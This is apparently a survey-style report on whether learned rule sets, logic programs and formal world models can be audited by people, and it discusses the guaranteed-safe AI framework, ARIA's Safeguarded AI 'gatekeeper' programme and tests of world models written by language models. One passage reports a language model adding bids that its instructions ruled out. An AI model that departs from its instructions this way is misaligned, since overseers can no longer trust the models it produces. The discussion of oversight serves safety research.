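# Whether learned rule sets and logic programs remain human-interpretable at realistic scale

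## Learned rules, logic programs and the claim that they are interpretable

A rule-based model is a machine-learning model that consists entirely of if-then statements. A learning program derives the statements from data, but they look like rules a person could have written by hand. Researchers have worked on such learners since at least the 1970s, and the models have long had a reputation for being interpretable, on the reasoning that people can read them and so can check them. Users of machine learning in high-risk settings already rely on that reputation. So do some proposals for safe AI, which depend on a human audit, an examination meant to establish whether a model has a stated property.

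### Rule sets, decision lists and decision trees

A rule pairs a condition with an answer. The condition is normally a series of *literals* joined by "and". A literal is a single test, such as "age over 50", or the negation of one. When all the literals hold for an input, the rule *fires*.

In a *rule set* (or decision set) the rules have no order. Two rules for flagging patients might be:

```
IF age over 50 AND smoker THEN high risk
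IF blood pressure over 150 THEN high risk
```

Usually there is also a default answer, here "low risk", for patients on whom no rule fires. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes each rule as a small classifier that can assign its label without regard to the others. That is convenient for a reader, but it leaves open what happens when two rules with different answers fire on the same patient. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, give a formal definition of decision sets with a separate line for this case, but the line contains only a placeholder for some tie-breaking strategy.

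A *decision list* puts the rules in a fixed order:

```
IF age over 50 AND smoker THEN high risk
ELSE IF exercises daily THEN low risk
```

In a decision list, the first rule that fires gives the answer and later rules are ignored. If no rule fires, the list returns a default. So if the first rule covers smokers over 50 and the second covers people who exercise daily, the second applies only to people who exercise daily and are not smokers over 50. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) compares a list with a rule set on a small classifier. The list is "if x1 then plus, else if x2 then plus, else minus", and the set is "if x1 then plus; if x2 then plus; if neither then minus". Both compute the same function, but each line of the set is true by itself, while the second line of the list applies only when x1 is false and x2 is true.

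A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions:

```
age over 50?   NO: low risk.   YES: go to the next question.
smoker?        NO: low risk.   YES: high risk.
```

Each path in a decision tree from the first question to an answer is a rule, so any tree can be converted into a rule set in which exactly one rule applies to each input. Siala and colleagues point out that the same conversion works for random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees and need a tie-breaking strategy to merge their answers. These models are usually considered black boxes, so the if-then format alone doesn't make a model readable.

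Now take a decision list over four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d:

```
R1:  IF a AND b             THEN 1
R2:  ELSE IF c AND d        THEN 0
R3:  ELSE IF NOT a AND c    THEN 0
     ELSE                        1
```

Suppose a=0, b=1, c=1 and d=1. R1 requires both a and b to be 1, and a is 0, so R1 does not fire. R2 requires c and d to be 1, and both are, so R2 fires and the answer is 0. R3 does not need to be checked, although its condition also holds. With three rules, six literals and sixteen possible inputs, a patient reader can work out the whole function in a few minutes (eleven inputs give 1 and five give 0).

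### Logic programs, with and without probabilities

The models above treat each case as a row in a table. A *logic program* deals in relations between things. Its building blocks are *predicates*, which are named properties or relations such as parent(X, Y), "X is a parent of Y". Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, begin with a toy rule under which anyone who builds lego and enjoys lego is happy:

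```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The symbol ":-" reads as "if", the comma as "and", and the capital letter stands for anyone at all. Another of their examples, here with longer names for the variables, finds the last element of a list (List, Rest and X can stand for anything, as A did above):

```
last(List, X) :- head(List, X), tail(List, Rest), empty(Rest).
last(List, X) :- tail(List, Rest), last(Rest, X).
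```

In English, the first line means that X is the last element of a list if X is its only element. The second means that, otherwise, X is the last element of what remains after removing the list's first element. The second line refers to the relation it defines, so two lines cover lists of every length, which no finite table could do. This also makes work for the reader, who must apply the second line six times and then the first line once to get from the word "machine" to its final "e" by hand.

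In pure logic, the order of the conditions in a rule does not matter. Cropper and Dumančić add that in practice the order of the rules often matters, for instance in the programming language Prolog.

A *probabilistic logic program* attaches probabilities to facts or rules:

```
0.3 :: infected(ann).
0.5 :: ill(X) :- infected(X).
```

Ann is infected with probability 0.3, and an infected person is ill with probability 0.5. The program treats these as independent chances, so Ann is ill with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

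### How a program learns rules

Many rule learners are greedy. They add one condition at a time, taking whichever helps most at that moment, and afterwards prune away conditions that turned out not to help. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that this can end with 200 conditions where 5 would have given the same accuracy, and names the classic tree learners C4.5 and CART as offenders. The alternative is to write down what a good model would be and search for the best one:

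$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of candidate models, $n$ is the number of training cases, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on model size. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The problem is computationally hard in general. For decision lists, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that Rudin describes, makes the search manageable by using theorems to rule out most candidates without evaluating them. It found a provably best list for one Florida county's arrest data in under a minute.

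Learning logic programs is called *inductive logic programming* (ILP). Given background knowledge and positive and negative examples, the learner searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. The space of candidate programs is infinite without restrictions, so the user limits it, for example by capping the number of variables in a rule. Some systems start from an overly general program and specialise it, others start from an overly specific one and generalise it, and some newer ones use an off-the-shelf solver for the search. Most predicates in the learned rules come from the background knowledge, so they have names that a person chose, but the learner may also invent new ones.

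### The case for calling them interpretable

In 1988 Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, proposed three grades of machine learning. A *weak* learner predicts better as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. An *ultra-strong* learner can also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

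Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion, and anything that outputs rules meets the strong one by construction. To claim that rules are inherently interpretable is to claim that meeting the strong criterion more or less guarantees meeting the ultra-strong one. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) makes this claim in its simplest form, in a list of ILP's advantages: "Learned hypotheses are logic programs, so they are comprehensible by humans." This infers comprehensibility from the form of the hypotheses alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) instead treats the ultra-strong criterion as an empirical matter that only a trial with people can settle, and dates the first successful demonstration to 2018, thirty years after Michie set the test.

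ILP researchers have reasons besides the format for calling logic programs interpretable. Cropper and Dumančić think people can read these programs easily because logic resembles natural language, and they cite ILP's record in science. In 1992, an ILP system named Golem learned from pairs of drugs which of the two was more active. One of its rules makes drug A better than drug B if B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and a group of flexibility above 6 at position 3, while A's group at position 3 has polarisability 1, no hydrogen donor, and less flexibility than B's. A chemist can dispute any one of those conditions, which is hard to do with a table of network weights. But this is a single rule, and assessing it takes a chemist. Cropper and Dumančić are fairly restrained in their own comparison of ILP with statistical learning, where they list explainability as "possible" for ILP and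 "difficult" for statistical learning.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to keeping a black box and building a separate model to explain it. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user has no sure way of knowing which those are. Even close agreement proves little about how the black box works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. A rule list avoids these problems because people can read the rules that make the predictions.

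Her main exhibit is a list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
IF age 18-20 AND male                      THEN predict arrest within two years
ELSE IF age 21-23 AND 2-3 prior offences   THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF more than three priors             THEN predict arrest
ELSE                                       predict no arrest
```

On that county's data, the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of these entries, over half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. A judge can also easily see what the short list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves that out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

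Rudin's comparison of a short rule list with COMPAS shows less than it first appears to, partly because, by her own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand and its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore between a short list and a secret score, and it leaves open whether a short list could replace a large neural network. Her broader claim about accuracy covers structured data with meaningful features, where she finds little difference between simple and complex classifiers after careful preparation of the data. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, for instance, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She also reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. This is some evidence, since she has worked on many such problems, but it is one researcher's experience.

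Rudin defends small, optimised models with meaningful inputs, a category that excludes many learned rule sets. She calls interpretability a domain-specific notion with no all-purpose definition. For structured data she often measures it by sparsity, reasoning that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. She describes the output of greedy rule learners as often inaccurate, uninterpretable or both.

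### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers call models interpretable without arguing for it, and he distinguished three properties that these papers conflate under that word.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take an input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the answer. Lipton observes that it may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single computation, which don't always grow together. A full decision tree ten questions deep has 1,024 possible end points, but classifying one patient takes only ten questions. The program for finding the last element of a list is two lines long, but its computation grows with the length of the list.

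*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features fail this test. So does the four-input list above, because nobody can say what a, b, c and d are, even though anyone can simulate it. A hospital model with ten thousand rules in plain medical language would be decomposable but too large for anyone to simulate. Lipton warns that even in models that seem decomposable, a weight that looks self-explanatory may depend on what else is in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

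*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee. CORELS presumably does well by this standard, since it certifies that its rule list is optimal for its objective. Algorithmic transparency is probably the least useful of the three properties to someone judging a finished model.

Lipton concludes that rule-based systems, linear models and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but human capacity is limited enough that their answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models can grow past any limit in that range. An unwieldy rule list may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton argues from the limits of human cognition and ran no trial with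 readers. Lipton and Rudin both make interpretability depend on size, and they differ mainly in how often they expect a small model to be good enough.

Some researchers define interpretability more strictly. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) counts a model as interpretable only if every decision has both a short explanation of why the model made it and a short explanation of what would have changed it. Among commonly used model families, only decision trees of small bounded depth meet this definition. In *No silver bullet* (2023), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev require that a person be able to find an abductive explanation by inspection. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of input values that by itself guarantees the model's answer. They argue that even simple decision trees and decision lists fail this requirement.

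### The conditional version

A more recent statement of the claim includes its conditions. It appears in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), which reports the discussions of a working group at a French workshop. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit logic, often through *neural predicates*, whose truth or probability a network computes. A standard exercise for DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language of this sort, is adding handwritten digits. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every possible digit, and a logical rule does the addition. If the network gives 0.9 to "3" for one image and 0.8 to "5" for the other, that pair contributes 0.72 to the probability that the sum is 8, and other pairs with the same sum add a little more.

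Marra and colleagues hold that neurosymbolic models are typically interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic parts. A user can then trace which symbols produced a prediction and how, and correct any symbol that is wrong. The trace is faithful to the logic, but it does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

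This is the opinion of specialists in a short position paper. They did not test it on readers or quantify how much complexity is too much. Still, it is more useful than the unconditional claim because someone can check it for a particular model. Bounded reasoning corresponds roughly to Lipton's simulatability, and agreement of meanings to his decomposability. Both conditions also make sense for models with no neural part. A list of two thousand rules is hard to keep within the bound on reasoning, and a predicate named "smoker" misleads its reader if the underlying records show only whether someone has ever smoked.

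The two conditions are not equally easy to check. Anyone can count rules, but the count can understate the complexity of a probabilistic program. Marra and colleagues note that exact inference may require compiling the program into a circuit exponentially larger than the original formula. A mismatch of meaning may not be visible in the text, since a model can satisfy all its rules and give right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

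## Deciding what a safety argument needs a human reader to do

Whether a rule set is readable enough depends on what its reader has to do with it. A safety argument may need someone to predict one output, explain one output, establish that a behaviour never occurs, or confirm that a model or specification matches the real world. These tasks require different kinds of transparency, so a model that suits one can be useless for another.

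### Four jobs for a reader

Take an invented system that fills a water tank:

```
CONTROLLER
  IF level under 95 cm           THEN open the inlet for a minute
  ELSE                                keep it closed for a minute

WORLD MODEL
  IF inlet open for a minute     THEN level rises by 2 to 3 cm
  IF inlet closed for a minute   THEN level stays the same or falls

SPECIFICATION
  level never goes above 100 cm
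```

The controller chooses actions, the world model describes how the tank responds to them, and the specification lays down what must never happen.

*Predicting one output* is the simplest job. Anyone can work out from the controller's two rules that it opens the inlet at 90 cm. This requires simulatability (being able to step through the model by hand) but not decomposability (knowing what the parts mean), so a reader would do just as well if "level" were renamed "x7". Failure is easy to detect by running the model and comparing its output with the reader's prediction.

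Correct predictions alone do little to support a safety argument. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answer in a huge table of unknown origin. A reader can predict any answer by finding the right line in the table, but 120 correct answers give no assurance about the next one.

*Explaining one output* means giving the reason for it, for example that the inlet opened at 90 cm because the level was under 95. This helps only a reader who knows what "level" measures, so the job needs decomposability, at least for the parts of the model that produced the output. The reader may also accept a plausible reason that isn't the real one. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. The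 car then stops correctly, but the trace of its reasoning contains a false reason. The mistake becomes dangerous once engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for people.

*Establishing that a behaviour never occurs* means covering every input at once. For the tank, there are two cases. Below 95 cm the inlet opens, but the level rises by at most 3 cm, so it stays below 98 cm. At 95 cm or more the inlet stays closed and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 100 cm therefore never exceeds 100 cm.

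Hundreds of interacting rules would produce too many combinations for a person to consider, but a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists, may still manage. It needs neither simulatability nor decomposability, because it manipulates symbols without regard to their meaning. A program with access to Worden's multiplication table could check every line against the definition of multiplication, because the table is finite, so his claim that nobody could prove any useful general property of it seems too strong. A human reader couldn't do the same only because the table is too long. A reader who overlooks an input while checking may not find out until that input comes up.

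*Confirming that the model matches the world* means checking whether the level really never rises by more than 3 cm a minute. If the water pressure increased and the true figure became 6 cm, a tank at 94.9 cm would reach 100.9 cm and overflow, although the proof would still be valid. Rain, which isn't in the world model, would have a similar effect. The specification needs the same scrutiny, because somebody has to know that the rim is at 100 cm and not at 98 cm.

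This job requires decomposability, meaning that the reader must know what each symbol refers to and where each number came from. Some simulation also helps, because rules that look right separately can have a false consequence together. But no calculation inside the model can reveal a fact that its makers left out. Marra and colleagues note that formal guarantees in general have the same limit, since a model may provably satisfy its specification and still not behave as its user intended.

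### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want machines to do most of the work of ruling out dangerous behaviour. Their seventeen-author position paper describes a family of proposals with the same three components as the tank, apart from the controller itself:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. It is necessary because an AI system produces outputs, whereas safety usually concerns outcomes. Without a world model, a proof can cover what the system does but not whether anyone gets hurt.
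- A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The AI system itself can be of any kind. If a neural network with millions of weights replaced the two-rule controller, the verifier would only have to show that the network never opens the inlet above 97 cm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds even if the system remains uninterpretable.

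Their scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 covers sound bounds and proofs of any length. They go further in a footnote and say that Level 9 is enough where a formal proof exists, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand the checker, but not the AI system or the proof.

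The world model has a scale of its own, ordered by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody built it successfully:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned model that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
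- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models of real-world phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

(The paper also rates models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to square with these definitions.)

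Only Level 3's definition includes human reading, and it sets no limit on the model's size and no procedure for the audit. Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should "ideally" be interpretable so that people can trust it. They also ask that the model, or its relevant aspects, be auditable or monitorable while the system runs. Monitoring is an alternative to reading because it compares the model's predictions with what happens. It would detect the water in a tank rising by 6 cm in a minute, though perhaps only after the tank had overflowed. For specifications, one of the eight levels consists of parts that an AI has written and people have audited.

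The framework covers learned logic under *probabilistic programs*, which combine symbolic code with explicit uncertainty and include the probabilistic logic programs of the previous section. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers can't write an accurate enough model of, say, the world economy by hand, and suggest that large language models write such programs instead. They say the programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language models have trained on human code, or if the programs are forced or encouraged to survive translation into natural language and back. They place this method at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly the programs are audited, and expect predictive accuracy to be its main difficulty.

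Resembling human code makes a program easier to start reading, but doesn't guarantee that people can audit a long one. Translating the program into English and back tests only whether the two versions agree. The claim "the level rises by at most 3 cm a minute" would pass that test even if it were false.

The strongest reason to have a person read the world model rather than the policy, the part that chooses actions, is that the world model may be much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They treat this as an empirical question for each domain and concede that the advantage may not hold where people are involved. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both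 interpretable and highly accurate.

Their remedy is to describe a set of things a person might do and make the verifier prove safety for all of them. For example, a model of a pedestrian could allow her to wait or step out at any moment, without predicting which, and a reader can check a statement like that. But if the set is wide enough to include everything people do, there may be very little that the AI system can provably do safely.

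### Who has to judge the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, objects to this division of labour. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still convince him that the world model is accurate enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it will or won't. He still wants formal verification in the portfolio of safety methods.

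Andrew Dickson (2024) develops the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that a proof is about a system of symbols, so at best it guarantees something about a rough approximation of the world over short periods. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

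The framework's proponents hope to bound the harm from synthetic DNA. Dickson thinks researchers would have to simulate whole human bodies for years to predict precisely what a new virus does to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this objection uncharitable because the framework paper also has much narrower targets, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and meeting that target doesn't require simulating a body. The commenter seems right about the narrow targets. But the paper also proposes an agent that keeps the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence below a bound, and Dickson's objection applies to that agent.

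Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that the verifier has proved the system safe for $n$ steps within the model. Then

$$P(\text{safe in the real world for } n \text{ steps}) \;\geq\; (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

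With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps and only about 37% for 1,000. The formula accounts for this decline, but estimating $\varepsilon$ still requires the same comparison of the model with the world.

Accurate world models may be possible and still be unreadable to people. Another argument that they must be possible is that an AI system would need accurate predictions to carry out complicated dangerous plans, but that system's own world model might be as opaque as the rest of it.

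Their last answer, the most convincing, is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling also depends on someone being right about what could go wrong. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but it doesn't reduce how much a human has to read.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The framework's proponents claim that a proof can spare people from reading the policy. The critics mostly reply that somebody must still judge the world model, which the proponents accept. Their main disagreement is about how often people can judge it well enough to support a strong guarantee.

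Human behaviour is probably the hardest case. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions guaranteed to include the real ones. Perception is also difficult. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that an autonomous vehicle uses machine learning to build a model of its surroundings, and they describe the view among dependability engineers that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model.

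If a learned rule set is the policy, a proof may make it unnecessary to read the rules. But if the rules are the world model or the specification, a proof makes reading them more important, because the rest of the safety argument then depends on them.

### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described it as a £59 million effort to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and to show how "gatekeeper" AI systems might control the risks of other AI systems.

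The plan changed that November. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped its machine-learning track just before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and auditability.

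Nora Ammann, another of the framework's authors, has since become director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The initial focus is now cybersecurity, where most of what must be modelled is software and hardware that people designed.

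The revised thesis is clearer than the 2024 paper about what people still have to do. Ammann writes that as machines take over the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit carefully. She wants tools that point out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee a much larger number of AI agents.

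The programme intends to store specifications and proofs as structured objects for machines instead of as text files, and expects to have orders of magnitude more formal material than anything so far. An auditor would therefore depend on software to select what to look at. The thesis describes this as a goal and reports no trial with auditors.

Ammann also says that for scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, the programme may have to verify only that they are consistent, not that they are correct. A solver can look for contradictions, and finding one is useful. But a consistent model can still be false in every important line, as the tank model was after the water pressure changed.

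Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the framework paper, has a related proposal called Scientist AI. In Worden's account, the system forms theories about the world from evidence but doesn't act on it. Another component uses those theories to answer questions about what a proposed action would do, giving probabilities, so the system can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a method of this kind in which a neural network learns to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data. They put it at Level 2, or Level 4 with additional checks, and suggest encouraging theories that people can inspect.

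Worden wants a stricter rule. He holds that a world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software, because otherwise no one could have a tractable theory of it, and that it must cover social and mental life as well as physics. These two requirements are in tension. His own multiplication table is conventional software, and it became intractable as it grew. A symbolic model of human society would presumably have to be far too large for an expert to read through.

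### World models that language models write

Language models can already write formal world models in quantity. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of these world models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn descriptions of situations into stochastic games. A stochastic game is a formal model that lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each next state and what each player can observe.

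Nine of the situations were simple games for which the researchers had written a reference model. Each language model tried each game three times, for 135 attempts in total. In 134 of these, the resulting model passed a strict mechanical check that it ran, that its probabilities added up to one, and that its states and actions fitted together. Only 28 matched the reference exactly.

The researchers scored the overlap with an F1 measure, which combines the share of the reference's structure that a generated model reproduces with the share of the generated structure that the reference justifies. A perfect match scores 1, and the average was 0.366. In the games, the usual mistake was adding things. The instructions ruled out invented bids, but for one bidding game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bids and 101 states, so a planner using that model would be solving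 a different game.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the comparison penalises legitimate differences, such as splitting one state into two. It also looks only three moves ahead. According to Djaffal and colleagues, when all five language models depart from the reference on the same game, the most likely cause is that the game's description can reasonably be modelled in several ways. Still, the gap between 134 and 28 is large, and these were small games with known rules.

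In most real situations there is no reference. Djaffal and colleagues describe three kinds of check for such cases:

- Mechanical checks show whether the model is well formed. In nine open-ended situations with several parties and competing interests, 104 of 135 attempts passed.
- Measures of shape, such as how many states are reachable and how much the model branches, can reveal something odd. They can't establish that a model is wrong, because an unusual shape may be correct and an ordinary one may misrepresent the situation.
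- Checks of meaning ask whether the model contains what it should. The researchers plan to have people read only the description and label features that a model must include, may plausibly include or must not include. A language model would then flag possible omissions and inventions, and the human labels would show how reliable its flags are.

The researchers have not yet run the human review. They used automated checklists instead, which passed all 135 attempts at the games, apparently including the one with the invented bids. The checklists also missed most of the changes that appeared when the researchers named the country in 14 culturally sensitive situations. Scores for meaning barely moved, yet for one workplace case Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states when the label was India and 16 when it was the United States. Nobody has established whether such changes are unjustified, but they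 could alter any safety quantity that depends on which outcomes are reachable.

So these models most easily pass the checks that computers can do alone. The Level 2 test in the guaranteed-safe framework asks whether a learned model assigns enough credence to human-made ones. It checks a little more, but only where scientists have already written good models. Elsewhere, someone who knows the situation has to read what the language model wrote, and the experiment did not measure how well people do that.

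A claim that people can audit a model should therefore name the job, and the evidence should come from a check that fits it:

| Job | What the reader needs | What failure looks like | Check that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one output | Simulatability | The reader's answer is wrong or takes too long | Give people new inputs and compare their predictions with the model's outputs |
| Explain one output | Decomposability, for the parts involved | The reader accepts a plausible reason that is not the real one | Hold the cited inputs fixed and see whether changing the others can change the output; compare the cited symbols with the actual case |
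| Establish that a behaviour never occurs | Neither, if a solver does the work | Nobody considered the input that causes it | Have a solver find a counterexample or prove that none exists |
| Confirm that the model or specification matches the world | Decomposability | The proof is valid and the harm happens anyway | Have domain experts list what the model must and must not contain before they see it; compare its predictions with new observations |

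## Measuring how large learned rule models are

Published rule models range from two-line programs to collections of several million rules. Nobody can read several million rules, so size alone sometimes makes a human audit impossible. But researchers measure size in different ways, so the same model can look small or enormous.

### What to count

Take an invented rule set for a bank:

```
IF income over 30k AND no missed payments   THEN lend
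IF homeowner AND no missed payments         THEN lend
IF bankrupt                                 THEN refuse
```

- The number of *rules* is three. This is the figure that most papers give.
- The number of *literals* is five, which is closer to the amount of text a reader has to get through.
- The number of *distinct predicates* is four, because "no missed payments" occurs twice. A reader needs to check the meaning of each predicate only once.
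- The *nesting depth* is one, because no rule refers to another. If the bank wrote "reliable" in place of "no missed payments" and defined it in a further rule, the depth would be two and the reader would have to look up the definition.
- The *part used for one prediction* depends on the case. For a homeowner who earns 20k, has never missed a payment and has never been bankrupt, it is one rule with two literals.

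Papers measure the size of a decision tree by counting its leaves (the end points that carry answers), its questions, or its nodes (leaves and questions together), so the same tree can be reported as 100, 99 or 199. Converting a tree into separate rules changes the count again, because the rules repeat the questions they share. A full binary tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 questions, but the equivalent 1,024 rules contain 10,240 literals.

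### Total size and size per prediction

In a full binary tree of depth $d$,

$$\text{leaves} = 2^d \qquad \text{questions per prediction} = d$$

so even a tree with over a million leaves needs only 20 questions for each input. Each extra question per prediction doubles the total.

Learned trees are lopsided and grow more slowly than this, but the gap remains. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees trained to imitate the neural networks that control a team of agents, a technique called distillation. Each agent's tree had about 1,801 leaves when limited to 15 questions per decision and about 4,201 when limited to 20. The paper presents the most frequent questions, such as the distance to the nearest target (18% of the total), as an interpretable audit trail. That seems generous, since a question's frequency shows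 what information the controller uses but very little about what it does in response.

The power grid control tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) is much smaller, with 100 leaves and a depth of 18. A single leaf near the top handles 89.6% of the sampled situations, so most decisions take very few questions. Typical decisions are therefore easy to follow, but someone looking for dangerous behaviour has to read the other 99 leaves, which cover the remaining 10.4% of situations. The paper also reports a random forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total and an average depth of 35.5, so one prediction could take as many as 3,550 questions.

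The largest gaps occur in rules for *knowledge graphs*, collections of facts such as (Bob, lives in, London). Rule learners use the known facts to predict missing ones. One of the best-known, AnyBURL, takes random walks through the graph and generalises each path into a rule by replacing some of the names with variables. Patil, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets*, counted how many of its rules take part in predictions. On UMLS, a graph of medical concepts, AnyBURL needed 20,000 rules to reach its best result, but a query used 58.5 of them on average. On CoDEx-S, a graph of general knowledge, the average was 15.9 out of 20,000. Over a third of the rules in each set were never active, and a reader cannot identify these rules from their text.

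A model is harder to audit than a figure like 15.9 out of 20,000 suggests. A person with only the printed rules would have to search all 20,000 to find the ones that apply. The ranking of answers also depends on rules that did not fire. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes a scoring scheme that gives each candidate answer the score of the strongest rule supporting it. So London comes first only because no rule supports another city more strongly, and a reader can confirm this only by considering every rule about where people live.

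In some models, the gap between total size and size per prediction disappears or reverses. A logic-gate network looks like a neural network, but each unit takes two inputs and applies one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR (*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, 2026). After training, it consists entirely of logic. Computing an output generally requires evaluating the whole network, so the size per prediction is about the same as the total. A recursive program's computation can be longer than the program itself, as when the two-rule program for finding the last element runs on a long list.

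Size per prediction matters most to a reader who has to predict or explain a single output. To confirm that a world model matches the world, a reader has to check every rule for errors, so the relevant measure is total size.

### Hundreds of rules for ordinary tables

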